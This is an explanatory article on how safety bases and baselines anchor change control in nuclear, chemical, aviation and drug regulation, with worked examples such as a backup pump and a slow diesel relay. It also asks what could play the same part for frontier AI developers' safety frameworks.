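# The approved safety basis as a prerequisite for change control, and what could play that part for frontier AI

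## What is a safety basis, and why does change control need one?

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to decide whether a proposed change to a plant, product or document may go ahead, and who has to approve it. Reactor operators, chemical plants, aircraft makers and drug companies all run some version of it. Each version applies a test that compares the proposed change with a state somebody has already accepted. If no accepted state is on record, the organisation has nothing to compare the proposal with.

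The accepted state is generally called a baseline, the fixed reference against which people judge a change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *baseline configuration*, defines the term as a documented set of specifications, "formally reviewed and agreed on at a given point in time", that people may alter only through change control. NASA's handbook chapter *Configuration Management* similarly describes a baseline as an "agreed-to description" of an item's attributes, and adds that the current approved version is the basis for the next change.

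Unlike a baseline of this sort, which need not concern safety, a safety basis is the documented description and analysis on which an authority accepted a facility or product as safe enough. The term has a legal definition at the US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear sites that contractors largely run. The department's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) defines a safety basis as a documented safety analysis plus the hazard controls that together give "reasonable assurance" of safe operation. The analysis has to describe the facility and its work, identify the hazards, evaluate normal, abnormal and accident conditions, and derive the controls from these. It therefore contains both a description of the facility and an argument that it is safe enough. The department must approve the safety basis before a new facility starts up, and the contractor must then work in accordance with it.

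Screening is the first comparison of a change with the baseline, to decide whether the change needs a fuller evaluation or outside approval. The Department of Energy requires a contractor to review any change in the facility or its procedures "as described in the existing documented safety analysis", and any test that the analysis does not describe. If the review finds that the change could make an analysed accident more likely or more harmful, or could create a new type of accident, the contractor needs the department's approval before acting.

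Chemical plants in the United States have a simpler test for which changes must go through change procedures. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the federal workplace safety regulator OSHA, exempts a "replacement in kind" from them and defines it as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A maintenance engineer therefore needs a valve's specification to tell whether a new valve is in kind.

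### Safe, or still what the authority accepted?

Screening determines whether a change departs from what the authority accepted. Whether the changed thing is safe is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997), a staff paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the commission's rule on reactor changes as a "regulatory threshold" that determines when a licensee needs prior approval, "rather than a safety or acceptability test".

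A change can be safe and still fall outside the accepted safety analysis. Draft guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US nuclear industry, gives an example (NEI, 2016). A plant's emergency cooling analysis relies on a diesel generator starting within 12 seconds. A new relay that slows the start from 10 seconds to 12 screens out, meaning it needs no further evaluation, because the existing analysis remains valid. A relay that slows the start to 13 seconds screens in, meaning someone must evaluate it before the plant can adopt it. This is true even if the licensee has already redone the analysis and shown that every safety function still works, because the accepted analysis doesn't cover a 13-second start.

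A facility can also match its accepted description exactly and still be dangerous because the analysis was wrong. Comparing the facility with its description won't reveal the error. The Department of Energy therefore requires a contractor that learns of a possible inadequacy in the analysis to put the facility in a safe condition, notify the department and evaluate the problem, even if nobody has proposed a change.

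Although screening cannot establish safety, comparing a proposed change with a document takes far less work than proving a plant safe again, and an operator can do it for hundreds of small changes without calling in the regulator. Thompson credited the reactor rule with giving licensees flexibility while preserving the basis of the commission's original licensing decision. Screening saves work only because the plant's safety has already been accepted, and the operator can rely on that conclusion for as long as the plant stays within what was accepted.

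### A backup pump

In an invented example, a plant has a backup pump that feeds cooling water to a tank when the main supply fails. Under the accepted safety analysis, the pump must deliver at least 90 litres a minute. The accepted description of the plant gives the pump's capacity as 100. The pump wears out, its maker no longer sells that model, and the closest replacement delivers 95.

An engineer with both documents can settle most of this in minutes. The description gives the old pump's capacity as 100 litres a minute, so the new pump, at 95, is a step down. The analysis shows that the plant needs 90, so the new pump is still adequate, but it reduces spare capacity from 10 litres a minute to 5.

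Real regimes would classify this pump differently from one another. If the 100 is a design specification, the new pump does not meet it, so under the OSHA definition it is not a replacement in kind and must go through the plant's change procedure. Under the reasoning NEI applied to the diesel, the pump would screen out, because the relevant figure is the 90 that the analysis relies on. Both rules give a definite answer because each compares the pump with a written number.

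If the description is lost and only the analysis survives, the engineer can still confirm that 95 exceeds 90 and that the cooling requirement holds, but can't tell whether the plant is still the one the regulator accepted. The missing 5 litres may have mattered elsewhere, perhaps to a fire plan that drew on the same pump. Nobody will notice the margin shrinking, either. If each future replacement only has to provide 90, the plant can go from 95 to 92 to 90 and lose its whole margin without anyone having decided to give it up.

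Without either document, the engineer has no approved figure to compare with the 95 on the new pump's nameplate. The engineer might test the old pump before removing it, find that wear has brought it down to 93, and report the new one as an improvement, but no one ever accepted 93 as adequate. Or the engineer could work out afresh how much water the tank needs. This new safety analysis may be good, and it can show that the pump is adequate, but it can't show that the change is minor enough to skip approval, because that requires comparing the change with what was approved earlier.

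### Four conditions for a usable baseline

The example implies that a baseline must be specific enough to compare against, accepted by someone other than its author, kept current, and changed only through the controlled process. This list of four conditions is this reference's own synthesis. The Department of Energy rule contains all four, scattered among its definitions and duties. The NIST definition doesn't specify who does the reviewing and doesn't require updates.

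Specificity comes first because a change cannot be compared with a vague description. If the description had promised "adequate flow", the engineer could not have said whether 95 met it. The description does not always need a number (a drawing or a list of permitted materials can serve), but two competent people should reach the same answer from the same text. Regulators sometimes fill a gap with a default. Thompson reported that where the commission had never stated an acceptance limit for a reactor, its staff used the value calculated in the plant's safety analysis report.

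The comparison has authority because someone other than the operator has accepted the figure. An operator that sets its own figure and answers to no one for it could have written 80 in the analysis as easily as 90, so a match would show only that the operator had kept to a number it chose. This condition is stricter than ordinary engineering practice, where a project team can agree a baseline internally. Internal agreement is enough to keep drawings consistent, but not to decide which changes may bypass an outside authority.

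An out-of-date record can lead an engineer to approve a later change by mistake. Suppose the 95-litre pump is installed but the record still says 100. A year later, another modification raises the cooling demand from 90 to 98. The engineer checks the record, sees 100, and approves a plant that is 3 litres a minute short. For this reason, even changes that need no review must be recorded. In a letter on the chemical rule, OSHA (2006) said that employers need not keep a file proving that a replacement was in kind, but must still compile information on all component parts, including replacements. Similarly, NEI says that a reactor licensee may still have to update the safety analysis report after a change that screens out.

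Without control over the document, a manager who wants the 95-litre pump could edit the description from 100 to 95 before ordering it. The new pump would then match the record, and no screening would flag it. This is why the commission staff held, as Thompson recorded, that licensees may not delete material from a safety analysis report unless the reason is a change to the plant or its procedures.

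Keeping a baseline current can conflict with keeping it under control, because the first requires frequent edits and the second slows them down. The Department of Energy reconciles the two by using the same review procedure for both and requiring the contractor to keep following the old approved safety basis until the department approves the new one.

### Frontier AI safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models have no document called a safety basis. The closest document most of them publish is a frontier AI safety framework, a policy on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from these models. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later.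 By December 2025 twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. Developers keep revising these policies; the survey used version 2.2 of Anthropic's, and METR's index, *Published company policies*, has since listed version 3.1.

Most frameworks have the same basic parts. They name risk areas, commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve that METR surveyed set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. All twelve describe safeguards on how the developer releases a model, and eleven cover the security of model weights, the files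 that would let a thief run the model. Eight set conditions for halting development. The frameworks also specify who makes decisions. At Microsoft it is executive officers or their delegates, at Amazon it is senior leadership, and at Naver it is the board or its risk management committee.

Change control could apply here to a developer's model or to its framework. A developer can change a model by training it further, giving it new tools or loosening a filter. The baseline for these changes would be a record of the model as the developer evaluated it, including its safeguards. A developer can also change the framework, by raising a threshold or dropping a risk area, and the baseline is then the framework's previous text. In the pump example, changing the model corresponds to fitting a new pump, and changing the framework corresponds to rewriting the 90.

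A change to a developer's safety framework can alter the verdict on a model even if the model is unchanged. Magic, a developer of coding models, set a score of 50% on a public programming benchmark as the point at which its fuller safety commitments begin, and reserved the right to raise that threshold with its board's approval. A model scoring 55% is above the threshold, but would fall below it if Magic raised the threshold to 60%. Other revisions are innocuous. In October 2026 Anthropic removed a completed goal, on testing its own safeguards, from the roadmap of safety goals that accompanies its policy. Anthropic's archive page, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, preserves the goal's February wording, so an outsider can compare the old text with the new.

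The legal texts that METR reproduces treat a model's risk assessment separately from the developer's framework. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must update a model's report when the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, and must attach a changelog, version number and date to each framework update. The California law also links the two, because each developer describes in its framework how it determines whether a model is "substantially modified" enough to require disclosure. The developer can therefore revise the rule that decides which modified models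 require disclosure.

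## How does a reactor's safety analysis report serve as the reference for changes?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a single test for changes at existing US reactors, whereas an AI developer in California writes its own test for which modified models require disclosure. Under the NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.59 (the number gives its place in the federal regulations), an operator compares each proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report (FSAR) and may proceed without NRC approval unless the comparison produces one of eight listed results. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the first version of the rule in 1962, and the NRC rewrote it in 1999.

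A company submits the FSAR as part of its application for an operating licence. According to the NRC's 1998 notice in the Federal Register, the FSAR describes the facility, gives the design bases and limits on operation, and presents the safety analysis. Design bases are the functions that equipment must perform and the values that bound its design. The safety analysis is a calculation of how the plant would respond to postulated accidents, such as a break in a coolant pipe, and how much radiation people would receive. Because the NRC reviews all of this before it grants a licence, the FSAR records both the plant that the NRC accepted and the reasoning behind that decision.

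The FSAR is easier to change than the licence itself. The licence incorporates a separate document, the technical specifications, which a licensee can change only by obtaining a licence amendment. A licensee may change what the FSAR describes without asking the NRC, provided it makes the comparison first and keeps a written record of its reasons. It reports these changes to the NRC at least every two years.

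Most changes are small. V. C. Summer's *Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (2023), for a power plant in South Carolina, opens with a log of revisions. Recent entries cover a new top nozzle for the fuel, the removal of a level probe from the system that purifies spent-fuel water, and the relocation of an equipment database after the IT department retired a VAX computer. According to the log's heading, changes since revision 22.02 went through 50.59 unless a bracketed note indicates otherwise.

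### What counts as a change, and a change to what?

The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, defines a "change" as a modification, addition or removal that "affects a design function", the way people perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it. A design function is a job that the plant's safety case depends on, such as a diesel generator starting within 12 seconds. Because the definition covers evaluations, a licensee can make a change without physically altering the plant.

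The legal definition of the "facility as described" in the FSAR includes the structures, systems and components that the FSAR describes, their design and performance requirements, and the evaluations (such as calculations) or methods of evaluation demonstrating that they will work as intended.

"FSAR (as updated)" means the report the applicant originally submitted, with its later amendments, supplements and periodic updates. For comparison with a proposed change, it also includes revisions from changes the licensee has evaluated since its last filing. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the NRC notice that accompanied the rewritten rule, explains that engineers should judge each change with the most complete and accurate information.

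Under this definition, the reference changes over time. An engineer replacing a pump for the second time compares the new one with the first replacement, not with the pump the NRC originally reviewed. An old plant's current FSAR also contains many edits that the NRC did not individually approve. The condition that someone other than the author must accept the baseline is met only indirectly, because the NRC accepted the original report and wrote the procedure under which the licensee may edit it.

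A licensee can also make a change by doing nothing. Thompson set out the staff's position that leaving a defect unrepaired past the first reasonable opportunity amounts to a "de facto change", which the licensee must evaluate. In 1999 the commission took a similar view of equipment that a licensee takes out of service for maintenance and leaves out for so long that the effect is the same as removing it from the plant.

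### Does the rule apply, and is the effect adverse?

Licensees mostly work from an industry handbook, NEI 96-07, which the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote to explain the rule. The handbook divides the review of a change into applicability, screening and evaluation (NEI, 2000). The NRC endorsed its first revision in November 2000 as an acceptable way to comply, and noted in inspection guidance the next year that most licensees used guidance based on the handbook.

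At the applicability step, the licensee excludes changes that another regulation already controls. Emergency plans and quality assurance programmes, for instance, have their own change rules and criteria. The commission allowed this exclusion to avoid duplicate reviews, "not as a means of avoiding change control requirements". Replacing a part with an identical one counts as maintenance and also falls outside 50.59.

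NRC staff objected to a draft of the handbook because "maintenance" could easily become a loophole. A table of their comments accompanies a letter from NEI's licensing director (Pietrangelo, 1999). The staff did not accept that connecting new equipment to a safety-related electrical supply was maintenance on the supply, or that loading a new type of fuel was maintenance on the core. NEI revised the draft to exclude both from maintenance.

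A change that the NRC itself prompted is not exempt either. The commission gave the example of a rule requiring plants to cope with a total loss of power. A licensee might comply by connecting a new diesel generator that was not built to safety-related standards to the safety-related power supply. The licensee would still have to check whether the connection made the supply more likely to fail.

The engineer then screens the change by determining whether it adversely affects a design function, the method of performing that function, or the evaluation behind it. At this stage, any adverse effect, however small, means the change "screens in" and goes to a full evaluation. Neutral and beneficial changes generally screen out. NEI gives the example of the dampers that seal off a control room after an accident. Making them close faster reduces the calculated radiation dose to operators, so that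 change screens out even though the licensee must update the dose analysis. A change that impaired the dampers and raised the dose would screen in. A change with both good and bad effects also screens in, and the evaluation concentrates on the bad ones.

An FSAR cannot mention every part in a plant. In the commission's example, it may describe a pump and its required performance without mentioning the bearings, but an engineer who changes the bearings must still work out whether the pump will perform as described. A change to one system can also affect another. If an ordinary heat exchanger adds more heat to a shared cooling system, that system may be less able to cool safety equipment. A baseline can therefore be fairly brief about parts, so long as it is specific about what the larger system has to do. The engineer needs a thorough knowledge of the plant to trace how changing a part affects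 the larger system.

Licensees may screen several modifications together only if the modifications depend on one another, as when a new pump needs more cooling. The commission worried that a licensee could otherwise combine a harmful change with a helpful one and find that the package needed no approval.

Screening exempts trivial work from the full evaluation. Commenters on the NRC's draft had complained that even minor additions would need one, so the NRC narrowed the definition of "change" to things that affect a function or its supporting evaluation.

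### The eight criteria

If a change is not screened out, the licensee evaluates it in writing. The licensee must get a license amendment before making the change if it meets any of eight criteria, all of which refer to the final safety analysis report (FSAR).

| Criterion | The licensee needs an amendment if the change would… | Words that point back to the FSAR |
|---|---|---|
| i | make an accident more than minimally more frequent | accident "previously evaluated" in the FSAR |
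| ii | make equipment important to safety more than minimally likelier to malfunction | equipment malfunction "previously evaluated" in the FSAR |
| iii | make an accident's consequences more than minimally worse | accident "previously evaluated" in the FSAR |
| iv | make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | equipment malfunction "previously evaluated" in the FSAR |
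| v | create the possibility of a different type of accident | different from "any previously evaluated" in the FSAR |
| vi | create the possibility of an equipment malfunction with a different result | different from "any previously evaluated" in the FSAR |
| vii | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | limit "as described in the FSAR" |
| viii | depart from a method of evaluation used for the design bases or safety analyses | method "described in the FSAR" |

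The criteria on frequency, likelihood and consequences require a before-and-after comparison, and the FSAR provides the baseline. How large a "minimal" increase may be is disputed. The criteria on new accidents and new malfunction results work more like checking a list, so their reliability depends on the list. In an example from Pietrangelo's table, a plant replaces the analogue controller for its feedwater, the water that feeds the steam supply, with a digital one. The digital parts can fail for new reasons. But if the controller still ends up demanding maximum flow, minimum flow or no change, and the FSAR already covers those results, the malfunction does not have a different result.

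The barriers in criterion vii are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment building. A limit on gas pressure inside a fuel rod counts as a design limit for the cladding. A limit on burn-up (the amount of energy drawn from the fuel) does not, because burn-up affects the cladding only through quantities such as that pressure. The engineer therefore evaluates a change in burn-up by calculating its effect on the cladding.

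The word "alter" in the same criterion covers changes in either direction, so a licensee needs approval to tighten a barrier limit as well as to relax one. In the backup pump example, this would be like requiring approval for any change to the figure of 90 litres a minute, up or down.

Before 1999, the rule used a looser test, which required licensees to determine whether a change reduced the "margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification". Thompson found that this wording did not specify where in the plant's documents to look for the margin or from what point to measure the reduction. The criteria on barrier limits and methods that replaced this test refer to things an engineer can look up.

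### Why calculations belong to the baseline

Suppose the operator of the plant with the backup pump wants a cheaper model that delivers 85 litres a minute, less than the 90 that the accepted analysis requires. The operator buys new software, which calculates that the tank needs only 80. The operator writes 80 into the safety analysis and orders the pump, which now passes with 5 litres to spare. The plant has lost capacity without the regulator reviewing either step.

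In 1999, the NRC described in general terms how a licensee might revise an analysis, update its final safety analysis report, and then conclude that a later change needed no approval because the plant still satisfied the revised analysis. To prevent this, the NRC included methods of evaluation in the definition of the facility and wrote criterion viii to cover them.

The NRC accepted the plant based on the old software's calculation, including any conservatism in it, and under the rule only the NRC can decide to give up some of that conservatism. This applies even if the new software is more accurate and the operator has found spare capacity that was always there.

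Licensees may still change an element of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", where conservative means, roughly, less favourable to the plant than before. They may also switch to another method if the NRC has approved it for the intended application. In Pietrangelo's example of results that are essentially the same, a licensee moves a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation and the answers differ by less than 1%, the margin of error for that type of calculation. NRC staff insisted that sameness be judged by the results, so two similar methods do not pass if their answers differ by more than the margin of error.

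In 1999 an advisory committee to the NRC warned that the criterion could act as a "zero increase" constraint and recommended the wording "a minimal departure". The commission did not adopt that wording, so any flexibility licensees have comes from the definition of a departure.

NEI and NRC staff also disagreed over how much of a method the FSAR has to describe. Some reports give only the name of a computer program. NEI's draft would have let a licensee change the program without evaluation as long as the FSAR's description remained true. NRC staff rejected this because FSAR descriptions of methods are generally not comprehensive. Under the revised text, naming a program in connection with a specific analysis is enough to make it subject to change control. The licensee can screen out changes to the program only if they stay within the constraints in the technical report on the method and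 in the NRC's evaluation of it. A short FSAR entry can thus be specific enough because these longer documents contain the constraints.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening this control (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). Licensees would be able to make method changes that previously needed NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for verifying and validating their methods and dealing with uncertainty. They could also use quantitative risk results as evidence that an increase is no more than minimal. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in its announcement that the wider package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a separate rule on test data as the first major reactor rule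 finalised under the same executive order.

If the NRC adopts it, the agency would approve the licensee's way of checking methods instead of each individual method. That may be reasonable for a licensee with good analysts, but confidence in the recalculated pump would depend on the quality of the licensee's programme, rather than on the NRC having seen the calculation, as it does today.

### A diesel that starts one second late

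In NEI's diesel example, a relay delays the generator's start to 13 seconds, but the accepted analysis allows only 12, so the change has to go through all the steps.

The relay is a modification, not an identical spare, so 50.59 applies unless another regulation sets its own criteria for it. The engineer also checks the technical specifications. If they set a start time that the new relay would miss, the licensee needs a license amendment regardless of the eight criteria.

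Suppose they contain none. The relay then screens in, and any revised safety analysis that the licensee has prepared becomes evidence in the evaluation.

NEI does not give the result of the evaluation, but the criteria show what the engineer would have to establish. A slow diesel does not cause pipes to break, so the accident frequency should stay the same. The likelihood of a malfunction depends partly on whether the new relay is as reliable as the old one.

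The consequences of the change take more work to assess. If the emergency pumps start later, the fuel may get hotter before water reaches it. The engineer has to check whether the revised analysis predicts a radiation dose more than minimally higher than the one in the FSAR. Even with no extra dose, hotter fuel might exceed a design limit for the cladding. The engineer also has to consider whether the delay could cause an accident or a malfunction result that the FSAR does not cover, perhaps because other equipment draws on the same generator.

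The last check is whether the licensee departed from an accepted method of calculation. It may have done so if it showed that 13 seconds was acceptable only by adopting a more favourable way of calculating doses. For the emergency cooling calculation, a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.46, sets criteria for changing methods of analysing a loss of coolant.

If the relay meets none of the criteria, the licensee can install it, keep the written evaluation, and include the change in its next report to the NRC. The accepted figure in the FSAR becomes 13, and an engineer who later proposes 14 will compare it with 13. If the relay meets any of the criteria, the licensee has to apply for an amendment. In the meantime, it may install the relay at its own risk if installation and testing do not themselves need approval, but it cannot put the relay into use.

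Thompson describes the rule as a threshold for approval, not a safety test, so the 13-second relay could require an amendment without being dangerous. The old version of 50.59 obscured this by calling any change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question". In 1999 the commission removed the term to keep people from confusing whether a change needs NRC approval with whether it is safe.

A clear result under 50.59 also does not establish that the relay is safe. The licensee still needs an ordinary engineering review to find out whether the relay works and meets the applicable standards. The two reviews overlap because lower reliability or a new type of accident matters to both. Engineers can use the same data in each.

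### The rule for new reactors

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a set of licensing rules designed to accommodate a wider range of reactor technologies. Under these rules, the FSAR remains the reference for changes. The definitions in the eCFR's *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval* closely follow those in the older rule, and the facility as described in the FSAR still includes methods of evaluation. The definition of "change" now refers to a "design feature or related functional design criteria", where the older rule refers to a design function.

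The criteria differ much more. Several of those in section 53.1550, which CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports* reproduces, concern event sequences. An event sequence is a chain from an initial fault, through the success or failure of the plant's protections, to an outcome. A licensee needs an amendment if a change would make a sequence risk significant when the analysis had not previously identified it as such, cause a sequence to exceed the evaluation criteria for such events, or raise the plant's overall calculated risk above an objective set under the rules.

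Other criteria are closer to those in 50.59. The licensee needs approval for a change that leads it to identify a new design-basis accident or more than minimally worsens the consequences of an existing one. It also needs approval to move equipment out of the "safety-related" class or to weaken the plant's defence in depth (its successive layers of protection) more than minimally.

A hypothetical example shows how the emphasis has shifted. An analysis expects a certain sequence once in 10 million years, and sequences become risk significant at once in a million. A change that doubles the frequency, to once in 5 million years, leaves the sequence well below that threshold. To make the change without approval under 50.59, the licensee would have to show that the doubling was no more than a minimal increase. Under the Part 53 criterion on risk significance, the doubling alone would not require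 approval. The licensee could make further changes of this sort without approval until the sequence neared the threshold, unless the overall risk or another criterion required approval sooner.

This approach spares both sides paperwork on increases that hardly matter, but it requires a more detailed baseline analysis. Under 50.59, an engineer can often reason from a description, for instance that a slow diesel does not cause pipe breaks. A Part 53 licensee needs a risk analysis that it can rerun with the change included. The analysis has to cover the relevant sequences, because the licensee cannot check a sequence against a threshold if nobody has identified it. Its estimates of frequency and consequence must also be accurate enough to show which side of the threshold a sequence falls on. An error that would be harmless in a rough ranking of risks could determine whether the NRC sees a change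 at all.

Under Part 53, a licensee needs an amendment to change the NRC-approved measure of overall risk or the objective that goes with it. However, the criterion on methods of evaluation is narrower than in 50.59. It covers methods for assessing design-basis accidents but does not mention those behind the wider risk analysis. It also adds an exception for methods that the licensee can use under a consensus standard endorsed by the NRC. Unless other requirements in Part 53 prevent it, a licensee might gain margin in the wider risk analysis by recalculating, much as the operator did with the pump.

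Part 53 also covers documents that contain few physical measurements. The eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* allows a licensee with an operating plant to revise its quality assurance programme without prior approval if the revision "does not reduce the commitments in the program description as accepted by the NRC". Revisions that do not count as reductions include correcting spelling, replacing specific job titles with generic ones, and adopting a newer standard that the NRC has approved. If a revision does reduce a commitment, the licensee must first send the NRC the affected pages, the reason for the change, and the basis for concluding that the programme still meets the requirements. The revision counts as accepted when the NRC confirms acceptance in writing or after 60 days, whichever comes first.

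Emergency plans have a stricter version of this test. The licensee must analyse whether a revision would reduce its ability to perform an emergency planning function, such as a capability needed to respond to a radiological emergency. If so, it must obtain a licence amendment. If not, it may make the change but must report it, with a summary of the analysis, within 30 days after the change takes effect.

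An AI developer's safety framework resembles these programme documents more than it resembles the accident analysis, because it also describes responsibilities, procedures and commitments. The NRC can control revisions to the programme documents because it has already accepted a particular text, and a reviewer can compare the new wording with the old.

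## What plays the same part in aviation and medicine?

A reactor's FSAR contains a description of the plant and the analysis that persuaded the NRC to accept it. Regulators of aircraft, drugs and medical devices also compare a change with something they accepted earlier, but they organise that material differently. For an aircraft, the design and the safety rules it had to meet are separate records. A drug application combines binding details with a lot of background information. For many medical devices, the reference is an earlier version of the device, which may differ in many small ways from the version now on sale.

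### Aircraft: the design and the rules it met

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft model's design, called the type design, by issuing a type certificate. Under the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the type design consists of the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration, information on the dimensions, materials and processes that determine its strength, and the airworthiness limitations in its maintenance instructions, such as replacement times for parts. It also includes any other data needed to judge later products of the same type "by comparison".

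Every copy of an aircraft is built to the same type design, so manufacturers check both production and changes against it. During certification, once the applicant has shown that a test aircraft conforms to the type design, nobody may alter it before it is presented to the FAA for testing unless the FAA agrees. Without this rule, the test results might not apply to the aircraft in the drawings.

The certification basis is the set of rules that the design had to satisfy. It normally consists of the airworthiness regulations in force when the manufacturer applied, plus any special conditions that the FAA wrote for novel features. The type certificate includes both the certification basis and the type design. The UK CAA's *21.A.31 Type design* says that the type design defines a product "shown to comply with the applicable type-certification basis". For example, a drawing in the type design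 might give the shape and alloy of a seat fitting, while the certification basis gives the load that the fitting must withstand.

An applicant who wants to change an aircraft needs both its drawings and the rules it must meet. The first step in the FAA's advisory circular *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) is to identify the "baseline product", the specific configuration that the applicant is changing. Comparing the proposal with that configuration shows what is new and which approved parts of the aircraft need checking again because the change affects them. Adding a cargo door in one place, for example, may change the load on the floor in another. The applicant must then show that the door and the affected areas comply with the applicable rules, which set how strong the floor has to be.

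### Which year's rules apply?

Aviation rules change, while a type certificate normally has no expiry date. A manufacturer that modifies an old model therefore has to know which version of the rules to follow. By default, it must meet the version in force when it submits its application for the change. It may use an earlier version if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that the change does not affect the part in question, or that the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety. The earlier version cannot be older than the one recorded in the type certificate.

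In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer applied for its certificate in 1990, when seat fittings had to withstand a load of 10 kilonewtons, and its approved fitting withstands 14. In 2010 the FAA raised the requirement to 15 for new designs, and the manufacturer now proposes a lighter fitting that withstands 12.

The new fitting is appreciably weaker than the one in the type design, so the change counts as "major" and the manufacturer has to show the FAA that it complies. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the manufacturer may use the 1990 rule, under which 12 is enough. If the fitting is part of a significant redesign, the current rule applies and 12 is not enough, unless the manufacturer can show that meeting the current rule would be impractical or add little to safety. A fitting that withstands only 9 fails under either rule.

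The figure of 14 corresponds to the backup pump's described capacity of 100 litres a minute, and the figure of 10 to the 90 litres a minute that the analysis required. In aviation, however, a public regulation sets the minimum, so the manufacturer cannot lower it by revising its own analysis.

Before 2000, many changes to aircraft did not have to meet the latest standards, and incremental approvals had accumulated into significant differences from the original product. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) gives this as the reason for a rule the agency adopted that year. The FAA now considers each change together with all previous relevant design changes. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction change, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. If a change is so extensive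 that the FAA would need a substantially complete new investigation, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

The text of the 2000 rule required applicants to show that the entire changed aircraft complied. In practice they had shown this only for the change and the areas it affected, and in 2012 the FAA amended the text to match. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, objected that applicants might now have several changes judged individually instead of by their total effect. The FAA replied that the amendment limited only what applicants had to demonstrate, and that the agency would still judge significance for the whole product, taking earlier changes into account. The rule's wording supports this reply, but the safeguard works only if somebody assembles the history of earlier changes.

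The FAA can also require manufacturers to re-examine designs it has already accepted, so an old certification basis protects them from newer rules only as long as the FAA allows it. For example, a special regulation on fuel tanks applied to large turbine-powered airliners with certificates issued since 1958. It required the certificate holders to review their tank systems against specified rules and to develop design changes wherever the systems fell short.

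### Drugs: the approved application and its label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug through a new drug application (NDA). The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* requires the company to notify the FDA of each change in "each condition established" in the approved application, beyond the variations that the application already allows. For example, if an application allows a process to run at 60 to 70 degrees, the company can move from 62 to 68 without notifying the FDA, but must notify it of a move to 75.

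The form of the notice depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's quality in ways that matter for safety or effectiveness. If that potential is substantial, the company needs FDA approval before it distributes the changed product. If the potential is moderate, the company generally notifies the FDA at least 30 days before distribution. If it is minimal, the company describes the change in its next annual report. Changes to the drug's formula generally need approval, but reducing an ingredient that affects only the colour goes in the annual report. A company cannot use this procedure to substitute a different active ingredient, just as an aircraft manufacturer cannot make a radically new aircraft under an old certificate.

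The approved labelling is part of the reference too, because the same tablet can become more dangerous if its label recommends a higher dose or omits a warning. Most labelling changes, including weakening a warning, need approval first. However, a company with new information can generally add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its submission.

The drug rule differs from the NRC's rule on the limits for a reactor's radiation barriers, under which a licensee needs approval to move a limit in either direction. The drug rule lets companies warn patients quickly, but it depends on having the exact approved text, because without it neither the company nor the FDA could tell whether the new warning is stronger.

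### Which parts of a drug application bind?

A drug application contains far more detail than anyone needs to control, and the phrase "each condition established" does not identify which details need control. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree common guidelines, addressed this in its Q12 guideline, *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019). Q12 defines established conditions as "legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality". Changing one requires a submission to the regulator. The rest of the application is supportive information, which the company can change without contacting the regulator. The company proposes and justifies which elements belong in each group, and the regulator approves the established conditions.

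Established conditions generally include the manufacturing sites, the sequence of production steps, the drug's composition, its storage conditions and shelf life, and the tests it must pass, with their acceptance limits. Supportive information includes the development history, results from individual batches, and the justification for the acceptance limits. The company would therefore be bound by a limit on an impurity but not by the justification for that limit.

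A drug company that finds a better argument for a looser limit still has to go to the regulator, because the limit itself is binding. A reactor licensee, by contrast, may revise many FSAR figures without asking the NRC, so the reactor rule also controls methods of calculation.

Aircraft rules also exclude calculations from the definition of the type design. An applicant submits them alongside the design, and for a major change must show the FAA how it established compliance.

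### A blender that may or may not bind

A mock example in the ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Q12 Annexes* (2019) shows how a company might separate binding from non-binding elements. As the company blends a drug powder with other ingredients, an analyser uses near-infrared light to check whether the mixture is uniform. The variation, expressed as a relative standard deviation, must stay below 5%. This limit is an established condition, but the blender's speed, typically 15 revolutions a minute, is not, so the company may adjust it to keep the mixture uniform.

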